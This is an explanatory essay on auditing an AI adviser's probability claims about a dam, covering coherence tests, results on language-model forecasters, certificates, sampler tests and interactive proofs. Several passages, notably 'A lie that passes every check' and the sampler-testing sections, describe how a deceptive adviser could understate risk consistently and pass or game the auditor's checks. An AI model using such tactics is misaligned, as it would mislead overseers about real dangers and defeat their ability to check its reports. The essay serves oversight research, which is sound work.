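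Paleka and colleagues also measure a violation by the profit it guarantees a bettor, but they calculate the bettor's winnings with the same logarithmic formula as the self-resolving market, using the real outcome instead of a final report. This gives small probabilities more weight. If an adviser gives the dam a 3 per cent chance of failing in one session and a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving in another, the figures add up to 102.8 per cent and the guaranteed profit is 0.017. Figures of 50 and 52.8 per cent have the same excess but guarantee a profit of only 0.0008. The logarithmic measure suits an auditor of rare disasters better than Andrews and Sarkar's, which treats the two cases as equally bad.

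Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when a bettor could make a profit of 0.01 or more from the model's estimates. Probabilities of 50 per cent for an event and 60 per cent for its opposite would allow a profit of 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of its negation checks, which compare the estimates for an event and its opposite.

### Fifteen newer models

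Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 pairs of a share and a date. They showed each model the share's last 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. The model then estimated the probability that the return would fall within each combination of one, two or three ranges, which made 14 estimates. It answered each question in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers.

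The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence distinguished the models much better than accuracy did, since 101 of the 105 pairs differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score. The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain because several of the models were trained on data from after the forecast dates and may have memorized some of the returns.

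The test doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask GPT-OSS-120B about single days two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was three to four times as large as for questions about the next day. It also rose when the questions linked two shares or several days.

Andrews and Sarkar added a short, irrelevant note to the question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention of a phone battery at 70 per cent. Most of these notes made the answers less coherent, and the worst increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the most harmful was an admission of ignorance followed by a gut feeling of "around 70%". Averaging repeated answers helped little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times on 95 per cent of the questions.

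Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) offers one explanation for this sensitivity to wording. A language model learns to imitate many authors who disagree. Suppose half of them believe a claim and half deny it, and believers write 60 per cent of the text in one style and 40 per cent in another. A perfect imitator will give the claim a 60 per cent chance when the question is in the first style and 40 per cent when it is in the second. If the model's estimates were used as betting prices, a bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 40, sell it at 60 and keep the difference. More training data of the same kind won't remove the gap, since the imitation is already perfect.

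### Repairing contradictory forecasts

Even if incoherent models are less accurate, making a model more coherent may not improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, finds the consistent probabilities that a bettor would use against its answers, and reports those instead. The program reduced violations of the rules it enforced, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve the Brier score. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but serious paraphrase failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

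Moving a set of incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, improves their total Brier score whatever happens, but it can make individual forecasts worse. In the dam example, 3 per cent for failure and 99.8 per cent for survival would become 1.6 and 98.4. The total squared error would fall from 1.9369 to 1.9365 if the dam fails, and from 0.0009 to 0.0005 if it survives. If the dam fails, however, the original failure forecast of 3 per cent was better than the repaired 1.6, and the improvement comes entirely from the survival forecast.

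In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did better by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They trained a language model to read a group of related forecasts from GPT-5.1, along with the evidence and arguments for each, and revise them together. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this cut the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. The score improved by only 2.7 per cent without the reasoning, and by 2.8 per cent when the forecasts were just moved to the nearest consistent set. A language model without the training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4 per cent less accurate.

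An auditor who sees only the final answers can't tell which kind of repair a developer has used, so the correlation between coherence and accuracy may weaken once developers train their models to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn of this, and note that an adviser that always answers 50 per cent passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, half of the training runs that rewarded only coherence collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration prevented the collapse, but a model with 7 billion parameters still reached near-perfect coherence partly by giving near-certain answers to most questions.

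### Estimates that drift

Estimates of the same event at different times should also be consistent. Suppose the adviser gives the dam a 3 per cent chance of failing, and an inspection is due next month. There is a 20 per cent chance that the inspectors will find seepage, which would raise the estimate to 11 per cent. Otherwise it will fall to 1 per cent. The average of the future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3 per cent, the same as today's estimate. If the average were different, the adviser should already have changed its estimate. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The estimates may move a lot, but the average change expected from the information the adviser already has should be zero.

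*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models' beliefs move predictably while they reason about a question. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the first model's belief at each step. The score is how strongly the current belief predicts the next change. A score of 0.04 means that a belief of 80 per cent will typically rise by 2.4 percentage points more than a belief of 20 per cent. The score was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move further toward what they already believed. Tests with more of this drift also had worse Brier scores.

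The second model's reading errors probably hid some of the drift. If it overestimates a belief at one step, its next reading will usually be lower, which looks like a change of mind in the opposite direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for such errors and adds a second test, from economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. On average, the squared changes in the estimates must equal the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). In the inspection example, the expected squared change is 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016, and the uncertainty is expected to fall from 0.0291 to 0.0275, which is also 0.0016. An adviser whose estimates swing back and forth while the uncertainty stays the same is overreacting to news.

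An adviser that underreacts to news has to catch up later, so its successive revisions will also tend to go the same way. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small language models 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item, and compared their revisions with those of human forecasters on Metaculus. The models often moved in the right direction but by far too little. However, an adviser that never revises its estimates shows no drift until the event resolves.

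### A lie that passes every check

So far the contradictions have come from honest errors. An interested adviser that knows the true probabilities can avoid them by lying about everything in a coordinated way. Suppose it believes that the dam has a 3 per cent chance of failing within twenty years, and wants the agency to believe 0.2 per cent. It also believes that there is a 20 per cent chance of an extreme flood in that time, a figure the agency can check against river records. The adviser takes the true odds of failure, with a flood and without one, and divides them by sixteen:

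| Possible world | Adviser's true belief | Weight behind its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, dam fails | 2% | 0.14% |
| Flood, dam survives | 18% | 19.86% |
| No flood, dam fails | 1% | 0.06% |
| No flood, dam survives | 79% | 79.94% |
| Total chance of failure | 3% | 0.2% |

The adviser then answers every question from the last column. It gives the flood a 20 per cent chance, and the dam a 0.7 per cent chance of failing if the flood comes. The false figures pass all ten checks because they all come from one probability distribution. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that once a set of answers passes the linear program, no further test of coherence can reject it. The audit is therefore complete, but a more elaborate audit of the same answers won't expose the adviser's lies.

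The lie can also go undetected when new evidence arrives. If the inspectors find seepage, the adviser works out the true odds of failure and again divides them by sixteen. Its estimate rises by the amount its earlier answers implied, so the auditor finds no contradiction. An auditor who tracked many dams might notice that the estimates rise more often than they should, but a rise for a single dam looks like bad luck.

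### Anchoring the answers to known facts

An auditor can limit an adviser's lies with anchors, which are probabilities the auditor knows from another source. Suppose the auditor knows that event A has a probability of 0.2, and that B has a probability of 0.5 if A happens. Then A and B happen together with probability 0.1. A fails to happen with probability 0.8, and in that case B might never happen or always happen. The probability of B must therefore lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

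More anchors narrow the range for the chance of a major repair to the dam's spillway. If the agency's records show that the chance of a major repair of any kind is 0.3, the chance of a spillway repair can't be higher than that. If the records also show that the chance of some major repair is 0.75 after an extreme flood, and the chance of such a flood is 0.2, then floods account for 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the 0.3. That leaves 0.15 for repairs without a flood. Adding this to the 0.1 chance of both a flood and a spillway repair gives at most 0.25 for a spillway repair. The range shrinks from 0.1–0.9 to 0.1–0.25, even though nobody has measured how often spillways need repair without a flood.

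For any number of anchors, a linear program can find the lowest and highest probabilities of B among the distributions that fit all the anchors. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, traces the problem to George Boole, who described it in 1854 as the object of the theory of probabilities.

Suppose the chance of an extreme flood within twenty years is 20 per cent, and the agency knows that one in ten dams of this type fails in such a flood. The chance of failure within twenty years must then be at least 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, so the agency can reject an estimate of 0.2 per cent. The adviser could still say 2 per cent when it believes 3. It could also argue that this dam is stronger than others of its type, and the agency would have to decide whether the one-in-ten rate applies.

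Extreme scenarios make good anchors because people often know what follows from them. If engineers know that half of all dams fail once water is pouring through the foundation, the auditor can ask the adviser to assume that this is happening and estimate the chance of failure. An adviser that divided the odds by sixteen would answer about 6 per cent, which the engineers would reject. To avoid detection, it would have to tell the truth about that scenario and instead understate the chance of reaching it. Each anchor leaves the adviser to lie about matters that the auditor knows less about, so the agency gains most from anchors on the events that contribute most to the risk.

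### Separate sessions and later questions

An auditor who wants to find contradictions should ask each question in a new session without shared memory. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared, because the model could make the figures add up. It also helps to get the main estimate before choosing the follow-up questions. Andrews suggests having a second model propose questions in response to earlier results.

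Checking estimates against each other catches an adviser that improvises. In one session, it might put the chance of a dam failing at 0.2 per cent. In other sessions, it might honestly estimate a 20 per cent chance of a flood and a 10 per cent chance that the dam fails in that flood. The last two figures imply at least a 2 per cent chance of failure, so the auditor knows that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

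A capable adviser can lie consistently without any memory of earlier sessions. Every copy starts with the same knowledge, so if each one divides the odds by sixteen, their answers will agree. This works only if every copy recognises when a question is about the dam. The auditor can make that harder by removing the dam's name and mixing its measurements with those of hundreds of invented dams. If one copy fails to recognise the dam and answers 3 per cent, the disagreement with the other answers exposes the lie. The adviser could avoid this by understating the risk of every dam, but then its forecasts for other dams would also be too low, and failures at those dams would eventually show this.

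Separate sessions can also make an honest adviser look inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues point out that their checks don't allow for forecasts that affect the outcome. In the bank-run example, a forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent would be accurate if published, so two honest copies of the adviser might give different answers.

### When there are too many worlds

Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events required only four possible worlds, one for each range of returns. But fifty unrelated yes-or-no events can combine in about a million billion ways. Finger explains that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which means that a coherent set always has a short proof of its coherence, but no known method always finds one quickly. If the rules combine conditional probabilities that have different conditions, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete and is probably harder still.

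Practical programs start with a few worlds instead of listing them all, then use a logic solver to find another that would bring the weighted worlds closer to the stated probabilities. They stop when the weighted worlds match those probabilities or when no other world would help. This often works, but it can take too long in the worst case.

Checking small groups of answers is faster but can miss a contradiction. In an example from Finger, a doctor believes that a disease requires at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60 per cent of patients. Any two of these percentages fit the theory, but all three together do not. If every patient had at least two of the genes, the percentages would add up to at least 200, but they add up to only 180.

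If fifty probabilities are coherent, some set of at most 51 possible worlds, with suitable weights, reproduces them all. The adviser can do the hard part, finding the worlds and weights, and supply them as a certificate of coherence. The auditor then only has to check that each world is possible and add up the weights. A Dutch book, which would show that the probabilities are incoherent, is also short, but it is harder to verify because the auditor may have to search all the worlds to confirm that it makes a profit in every one.

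A liar can produce the certificate from its reweighted worlds as easily as an honest adviser can from its true beliefs, so having one is not evidence of honesty. Lacking one is not evidence of dishonesty either. Dragonevskiy argues that any system with limited computing power can stay coherent only up to some level of complexity. An honest adviser that draws on thousands of reports may therefore contradict itself somewhere, while a liar that takes all its answers from one small, false model may never do so.

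## Bounds that certify an approximate calculation

Once the agency and the adviser agree on a probabilistic model of the dam, the agency no longer has to wait for an outcome or rely on the adviser's consistency, but it does need a way to check a number it cannot compute.

### What a certificate would have to show

A model with fifty yes-or-no events has about a million billion possible combinations of outcomes, and the exact chance of failure is the total probability of those in which the dam fails. Good software can sometimes group combinations instead of listing every one. But Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, point out that such sums are #P-hard in general, which means they are at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. So even an adviser with far more computing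 power than the agency will usually offer an approximation.

A certificate for an approximation would show that the true value lies between two figures. If the adviser says 3 per cent and the agency suspects exaggeration, a lower bound of 2 per cent is enough to rule out a true value of 0.2 per cent. If the adviser says 0.2 per cent, the agency needs an upper bound to rule out a much higher risk. Proving a lower bound only requires identifying enough ways for the dam to fail. An upper bound is harder to prove because it requires showing that there are no others.

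Sometimes the auditor can bound a probability without help, by simulation. If the auditor simulates 1,500 twenty-year histories of the dam and it never fails, the auditor can rule out a chance of failure above 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Simulation is less practical for very rare events, since ruling out a chance above one in a million takes about three million runs. It also doesn't work when the agency wants the chance of failure given its own inspection readings, because almost no simulated dam will produce exactly those readings.

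### Lower bounds from a proposal

An adviser can help by telling the auditor where to look. Suppose a certain disaster can happen in only two ways in the model: through jammed gates, with a probability of one in a million, or through a landslide, with a probability of two in a million. (A realistic model would have billions of ways.) The adviser supplies a proposal, which is a rule for picking one of the ways at random. The auditor draws from the proposal and computes

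(probability of this way in the model) / (probability that the proposal picks it).

If the proposal picks each way half the time, the result is two in a million for the gates and four in a million for the landslide. The average is three in a million, which is the correct total. As in the weighted drilling sample, dividing by the chance of selection makes the estimate unbiased, as long as the proposal can pick every way. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

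An estimate that is never negative and is right on average exceeds *k* times the truth with probability at most 1/*k*. If it did so more often, those occasions alone would push the average above the truth. An auditor who divides the estimate by 20 therefore gets a valid lower bound at least 95 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure can make the bound much tighter. If the auditor takes the smallest of five independent estimates, dividing by about 1.8 gives the same confidence, because the bound fails only if all five are too high.

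An adviser that chooses its proposal dishonestly can only weaken the bound. If the proposal never produces the landslide, every estimate is one in a million, which is too low but still a valid lower bound. If it produces the landslide once in a million draws, the estimate is almost always one in a million and very occasionally 2, which is impossible for a probability. The 1/*k* limit allows for these rare overestimates.

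The auditor must draw the samples after the adviser has committed to a proposal, using random numbers that the adviser does not control. An adviser that drew its own samples could discard them until it got a high estimate. The auditor also shouldn't let the adviser submit twenty proposals and keep the highest result, since that could multiply the chance of error by twenty.

The variational bound, which is common in machine learning, uses the same ratios but averages their logarithms. In the example, this gives the geometric mean of two and four in a million, or about 2.8 in a million. A geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary average, so this is a lower bound on the true total of three in a million. It equals the total only if the proposal picks each way in proportion to its probability, here one third and two thirds. For simple proposals, the auditor can calculate the average exactly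 instead of sampling, which removes the risk of an unlucky draw. However, Grosse and colleagues note that more computation won't necessarily bring the variational bound closer to the truth. A gap remains if no proposal of the chosen type can match those proportions.

### Why upper bounds are harder

The auditor can get an upper bound on an unconditional probability by subtracting a lower bound on the probability of the opposite event from one. If the dam survives with a probability of at least 99.8 per cent, it fails with a probability of at most 0.2 per cent. The lower bound must be very tight for this to work. If it came from dividing an estimate of 99.8 per cent by 1.8, the upper bound on failure would be about 45 per cent, so the auditor would need an exactly calculated bound or plain simulation.

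The conditional probability of a hidden cavity given the inspection readings is the joint probability of a cavity and those readings, divided by the total probability of the readings, which statisticians call the evidence. Suppose the auditor knows that the joint probability of the readings and a cavity is at least 0.002, and that of the readings and no cavity is at least 0.006. If the only known upper limit on the evidence is 1, the chance of a cavity could be anywhere from 0.2 to 99.4 per cent. If the auditor also knows that the evidence is at most 0.01, the chance of a cavity is at least 0.002/0.01, or 20 per cent, and at most 1 − 0.006/0.01, or 40 per cent.

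The upper bound on the evidence is the difficult part. The adviser could prove that the readings fit several explanations reasonably well, but the auditor needs to know that no other explanation fits them much better.

### Running the sampler backwards

Grosse and colleagues get an upper bound with a method they call bidirectional Monte Carlo. The forward half refines importance sampling. It draws a possible state of the dam from the model, ignoring the readings, and then gives the readings a little more weight at each of many steps. At every step it adjusts the state and records a correction factor. The product of these factors is an unbiased estimate of the evidence, so it provides a lower bound.

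The backward half starts from a state drawn with the readings fully taken into account and gradually removes their influence. The product of its factors is an unbiased estimate of one divided by the evidence. The reciprocal of this estimate is an upper bound on the evidence, because it falls below the true value by a factor of *k* or more with probability at most 1/*k*. The two bounds converge as the number of steps grows. Grosse and colleagues treat the answer as settled once the bounds are within a factor of about 2.7 of each other, which is close to the error the Bureau of Reclamation tolerates.

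The backward half only works if its starting state is an exact draw from the posterior, the distribution of possible states given the readings. In a one-step version, the upper bound is the probability of the readings in the state drawn. Suppose one dam in ten has a cavity, and the readings have a probability of 5 per cent with a cavity and 0.1 per cent without one. The evidence is then 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0059. An exact draw will have no cavity about 15 per cent of the time, and the upper bound will then be 0.001, far below the evidence. The 1/*k* limit allows for failures at that rate. But an adviser that supplies the draw itself can choose the state without a cavity every time, and the bound will then always be false.

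To simulate readings, the auditor samples a state of the dam from the model and generates readings from it. That state is already an exact draw from the posterior for those readings. No such draw is available for the real dam's readings, except in special models that allow exact sampling. Grosse and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on the evidence for real data. Bidirectional Monte Carlo is therefore mainly a way to test the adviser's software on simulated dams.

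### Testing the adviser's software

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, use the gap between the two bounds in a test called BREAD for samplers, which are programs that draw possible states at random instead of calculating the posterior directly. On simulated data, the gap is on average at least as large as the Jeffreys divergence between the sampler's output and the true posterior. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

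The bound may be too loose for rare events. If a sampler gives the dam a 0.2 per cent chance of failing when the correct figure is 3 per cent, the divergence for that event is only 0.077. In a small test problem where the sampler worked well, the true divergence was 0.005 but BREAD's bound was 0.071, barely low enough to rule out such an error. In a harder problem, where the sampler did not move easily between separate clusters of likely states, the true divergence was 1.09 and the bound was 1.18.

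To apply the results to real data, BREAD simulates data using settings estimated from the real data set, then compares how the lower bounds improve on the simulated and real data. The paper describes this step as heuristic. An untrusted adviser could exploit it by supplying settings that produce unusually easy data, or by running a good sampler on the simulated dams and a bad one on the real dam. The auditor would need to estimate the settings independently and run the same fixed program on both data sets.

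*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) compares the adviser's sampler with a trusted "gold standard" sampler on the real data, so it needs no simulated data. It estimates an upper bound on the same divergence, but between the two samplers' outputs. This requires reconstructing the internal random choices that could have led each sampler to a given output, so the auditor needs access to how the adviser's sampler works. In one test, AIDE detected that a sampler had missed one of two clusters of likely states, while a common check suggested the sampler was nearly finished. AIDE isn't yet practical for ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo, the most widely used family of samplers.

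AIDE helps an agency that can run a slow, reliable program once and wants to check a faster one for daily use. It gives no protection if the adviser also supplies the gold standard, since both programs could miss the same cluster. An agency that had its own gold standard for the dam could get the answer directly from it.

Simulation-based calibration resembles the calibration test for forecasts. The auditor draws a state from the model, simulates readings from that state, and runs the adviser's program to get, say, 99 draws from the posterior given those readings. The auditor ranks the true state among those draws by some quantity, such as the size of the cavity. If the program is correct, all 100 ranks are equally likely, so over many repetitions the ranks should be evenly spread.

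A program that ignores the readings and samples from the model's starting distribution passes this test, just as a forecaster who always states the base rate passes a calibration test. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking the draws by how probable they make the readings. In their example, a handful of simulations exposed a program that ignored all the data, and about 20 exposed one that ignored one data point out of three. When the program ignored one out of twenty, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although ranking by the probability of the ignored point alone revealed it quickly.

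Modrák and colleagues prove that for every wrong program there is some quantity whose ranks reveal the error, but their general method for finding it requires the correct posterior. They also construct a wrong program that passes the usual tests because its errors for one kind of data cancel its errors for another. They found it hard to think of an innocent mistake that would do this, but an adviser that knows which quantities the auditor will use could do it on purpose. The auditor should therefore choose some of the quantities after the adviser has finalized its program.

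A program can also be right for most simulated dams and wrong for the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) concentrates the test on the observed data. The auditor draws states from the program's own posterior for the real readings, simulates additional readings from those states, and runs the program again on the old and new readings together. The simulated cases then resemble the real one, which makes it harder for an adviser to treat them differently. But an adviser that lies consistently, for example by secretly dividing the starting odds of a cavity by sixteen, can still pass. The original version of the test can catch this lie because the auditor draws the states from the agreed model.

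### Counting with a certificate

Model counting can give both upper and lower bounds for real data. A model counter takes a logical formula, such as a description of every way the dam can fail, and counts the combinations of yes and no answers that satisfy it. If each answer is decided by a fair coin toss, the probability of failure is that count divided by the total number of combinations. Other probabilities need extra coins. For example, an event with probability 3/8 can be represented by three coins landing in any of three chosen patterns out of the eight possible.

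The program ApproxMC estimates the count by adding random constraints. For each constraint, it picks some of the answers at random and requires the number of yeses among them to be odd, or requires it to be even. Each constraint removes about half the solutions. The program keeps adding constraints until few enough solutions remain to list, then doubles their number once for each constraint. If two constraints leave 46 solutions, the estimate is 184. The program repeats this process several times and takes the median estimate.

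Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, add a certificate that gives, for each round, the number of constraints, a list of solutions showing that one fewer constraint would have left too many, and a list of all the solutions that remained. The auditor's program confirms that every listed solution satisfies the formula and the constraints. It also needs a proof that the second list is complete, because an incomplete list could not establish an upper bound. The published certificate omits this proof, so the checking software uses a solver to find it and a separate program to verify it.

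Tan and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks mathematical proofs line by line, to verify that the method works, and then derived the auditor's program from that proof. The theorem holds however the counter behaves, even if it has the random constraints in advance. The checker accepts an estimate outside the promised range with probability at most *δ*. With the default settings, the range runs from the true count divided by 1.8 to the true count times 1.8, and *δ* is 20 per cent. More rounds reduce *δ* quickly. If the dam's true chance of failure were 3 per cent, a correct certificate would give a figure between 1.7 and 5.4 per cent, which rules out 0.2 per cent. For a conditional probability, the agency needs two counts, one for the evidence and one for the evidence together with the event, so the errors can multiply.

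An adviser can't change the result for a given set of random constraints, but it could still claim a technical fault whenever it dislikes the result. If the auditor draws new constraints after each claim, the adviser can keep claiming faults until it gets a misleading set. The auditor should therefore count a missing certificate as a failure.

The counter solved 1,202 of 1,896 test problems with certificates, and the checker confirmed 1,018 of those within the same time and memory limits. On the confirmed problems, checking took on average 4.6 times as long as counting. At present, the method is therefore more useful to an agency that distrusts the adviser's software than to one that lacks computing power. An adviser that supplied the completeness proofs would do part of this work, and protocols with several rounds of questions can reduce the auditor's share further. Tan and colleagues also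 found a bug in ApproxMC's solver and a slight bias in how it drew random bits, both unknown to its developers.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) certifies approximate counts for formulas that include a simple kind of neural network. *count-catcher* (2026) turns certificates for exact counts into theorems in the proof assistant Lean, without listing the solutions.

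### Systems that change at random

Some models describe how a dam changes from year to year. Suppose that each year a sound dam has a 1 per cent chance of starting to seep and a 4 per cent chance of being retired for good; otherwise it stays sound. A seeping dam has a 10 per cent chance of failing and a 50 per cent chance of becoming sound again after repairs; otherwise it keeps seeping. The agency wants to know the chance that the dam ever fails.

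An adviser can certify an upper bound by attaching a number to each state. Suppose it gives 5 per cent for a sound dam, 21 per cent for a seeping one, 0 for a retired one and 100 for a failed one. The auditor checks that each number is at least as large as the average of the numbers one year later:

- Sound: 0.95 × 5 + 0.01 × 21 + 0.04 × 0 = 4.96, which is below 5.
- Seeping: 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 21 + 0.5 × 5 = 20.9, which is below 21.

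The dam's number can rise or fall as the dam changes state, but on average it never rises. It is never below zero, and it reaches 100 if the dam fails. If a sound dam, which starts at 5, failed more than 5 per cent of the time, the average would eventually have to exceed 5. The true failure probabilities are 4 per cent for a sound dam and 20 per cent for a seeping one, so both bounds hold. If the adviser claimed 1 and 10 per cent instead, the check for a seeping dam would give 14.5, which is above the claimed 10, and the auditor would reject the claim.

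A lower bound requires numbers that never fall on average, but that condition alone would let an adviser give every state 100 per cent, even a retired dam that can never fail, because all the averages would still match. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, therefore require a second number for each state, which limits how many steps away failure is. A seeping dam is one step from failure and a sound dam is two. A retired dam has no route to failure, so its lower bound must be zero. Lower bounds of 3 per cent for a sound dam and 18 per cent for a seeping one meet both conditions.

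Such certificates are much easier to check than to find, because the auditor only has to look one step ahead from each state. Chatterjee and colleagues verified the method in Isabelle/HOL and produced certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Their verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Producing a certificate usually took longer than the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million states. The checker uses exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic introduces rounding errors that invalidate many certificates.

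However, nobody has verified the software that turns a short description of the model into the full list of states. An adviser that controlled this step could supply a valid certificate for a model of a different dam. The auditor should generate the list independently, but this is impossible if the model has a million billion states.

For very large or infinite models, the adviser can give a formula in place of a list. Suppose a reservoir's level rises by a metre each month with probability 0.4 and falls by a metre with probability 0.6, and suppose for simplicity that it can fall without limit. The adviser claims that the chance of ever reaching a mark *n* metres higher is at most (2/3)^*n*. If the current value of the formula is *v*, the average value a month later is

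0.4 × 1.5*v* + 0.6 × *v*/1.5 = *v*.

One line of algebra covers every level. For a mark ten metres higher, the bound is 1.7 per cent. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, so these proofs are called supermartingale certificates. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses them for systems in which a program also chooses actions.

Much of this research is about whether something happens with probability one, which doesn't help an auditor choose between 3 and 0.2 per cent. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025), for example, includes a tool that finds such certificates automatically. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proves that for a broad class of claims about numerical probabilities, some certificate always comes within any chosen margin of the true probability. The adviser still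 has to find that certificate, and the auditor may need a difficult proof to confirm that the inequality holds in every state.

### The model remains unchecked

All these methods certify the calculation but not the model. In the dam example, the true chance of failure for a sound dam is 4 per cent if seepage starts in 1 per cent of years. If seepage starts in 0.05 per cent of years, the chance is about 0.2 per cent, and that figure can be certified just as validly. An adviser that wants the agency to believe 0.2 per cent can argue for the lower seepage rate while the two sides are agreeing on the model, and then certify the result without falsifying the calculation.

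Testing the software more thoroughly won't reveal this. Modrák and colleagues point out that simulation-based calibration cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data, because all the test data come from the model. They recommend separate checks against real observations. For the dam, those could include comparing the model with how often similar dams have started to seep, but there may be few records of what happened next.

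The agency can depend less on a disputed figure by certifying a bound that holds for a range of models. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates also cover systems in which somebody chooses an action at each step, and they can bound the highest probability that any choices could produce. The agency can therefore let an imaginary opponent choose the seepage rate each year, up to a maximum of 1 per cent. The upper bounds of 5 and 21 per cent still hold whatever rates the opponent chooses. But the maximum needs support from data or informal argument, and the certificate doesn't cover earthquakes if the model leaves them out.

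## Proofs and payments for calculations the auditor cannot repeat

A certificate for an approximate count gives the auditor a range, and the auditor's computer still has to do much of the computation. If the auditor can question the adviser, a few additions and multiplications can confirm an exact count.

### Questioning the adviser

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. A verifier with limited computing power, here the auditor, sends random questions to a powerful prover, here the adviser, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The check must limit the chance of accepting a false claim even if the adviser has unlimited computing power. The definition in MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) requires only that the auditor accept a true claim at least two times in three and a false one at most one time in three. Repeating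 the check a hundred times with new random questions and taking the majority result makes either error rarer than one in a thousand.

The sum-check protocol is an interactive proof for sums too long for the auditor to add up. Suppose a dam fails if its gates jam, its foundation erodes, or both, and a fair coin decides each event. (The odds are unrealistic, but they keep the numbers small.) Let *x* be 1 if the gates jam and *y* be 1 if the foundation erodes. Then

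*f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

is 1 if the dam fails and 0 if it survives. The adviser claims that the dam fails in 3 of the 4 combinations, or 75 per cent of the time. An auditor could check four combinations by hand, but the same steps work for fifty events.

The two sides work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The formula also has values at numbers such as 5 and 7, which are not possible outcomes, and the auditor uses these to question the adviser:

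- The adviser adds up *f* over both values of *y*, leaves the first variable open, and sends the result, *X* + 1. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 and checks that 1 + 2 = 3.
- The auditor picks a random number, say 5, for which *X* + 1 is 6. The adviser must now show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 6. It sends *f*(5, *Y*), which is 5 − 4*Y*, and the auditor checks that 5 + 1 = 6.
- The auditor picks another random number, say 7, and works out *f*(5, 7) without help. The result is −23, or 78 modulo 101. The adviser's 5 − 4*Y* gives the same value, so the auditor accepts.

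Now suppose the adviser claims a count of 2. It can't send *X* + 1, because 1 + 2 is not 2, so it has to send something false, such as the constant 1:

| Step | True count, 3 | False count, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's first message | *X* + 1 | 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Its value at the auditor's choice, 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Adviser's second message | 5 − 4*Y* | 1 − *Y* |
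| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Its value at the auditor's choice, 7 | 78 | 95 |
| Auditor's own value for *f*(5, 7) | 78 | 78 |

The false count passes both sums and fails only at the last step, where 95 is not 78.

The adviser could have escaped by luck. Its false first message and the true one are different straight lines, which meet at only one of the 101 possible points, *X* = 0. If the auditor had picked 0, the adviser could have told the truth from then on and passed. The lines in the second round meet only at *Y* = 35. The lie therefore survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. With *m* variables, none raised to a power higher than *d*, and arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, the chance is at most

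*m* × *d*/*p*.

For fifty variables, *d* = 1 and a 39-digit prime, this is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The prime must also be larger than any possible count, because an auditor working modulo 101, for example, can't tell 3 from 104.

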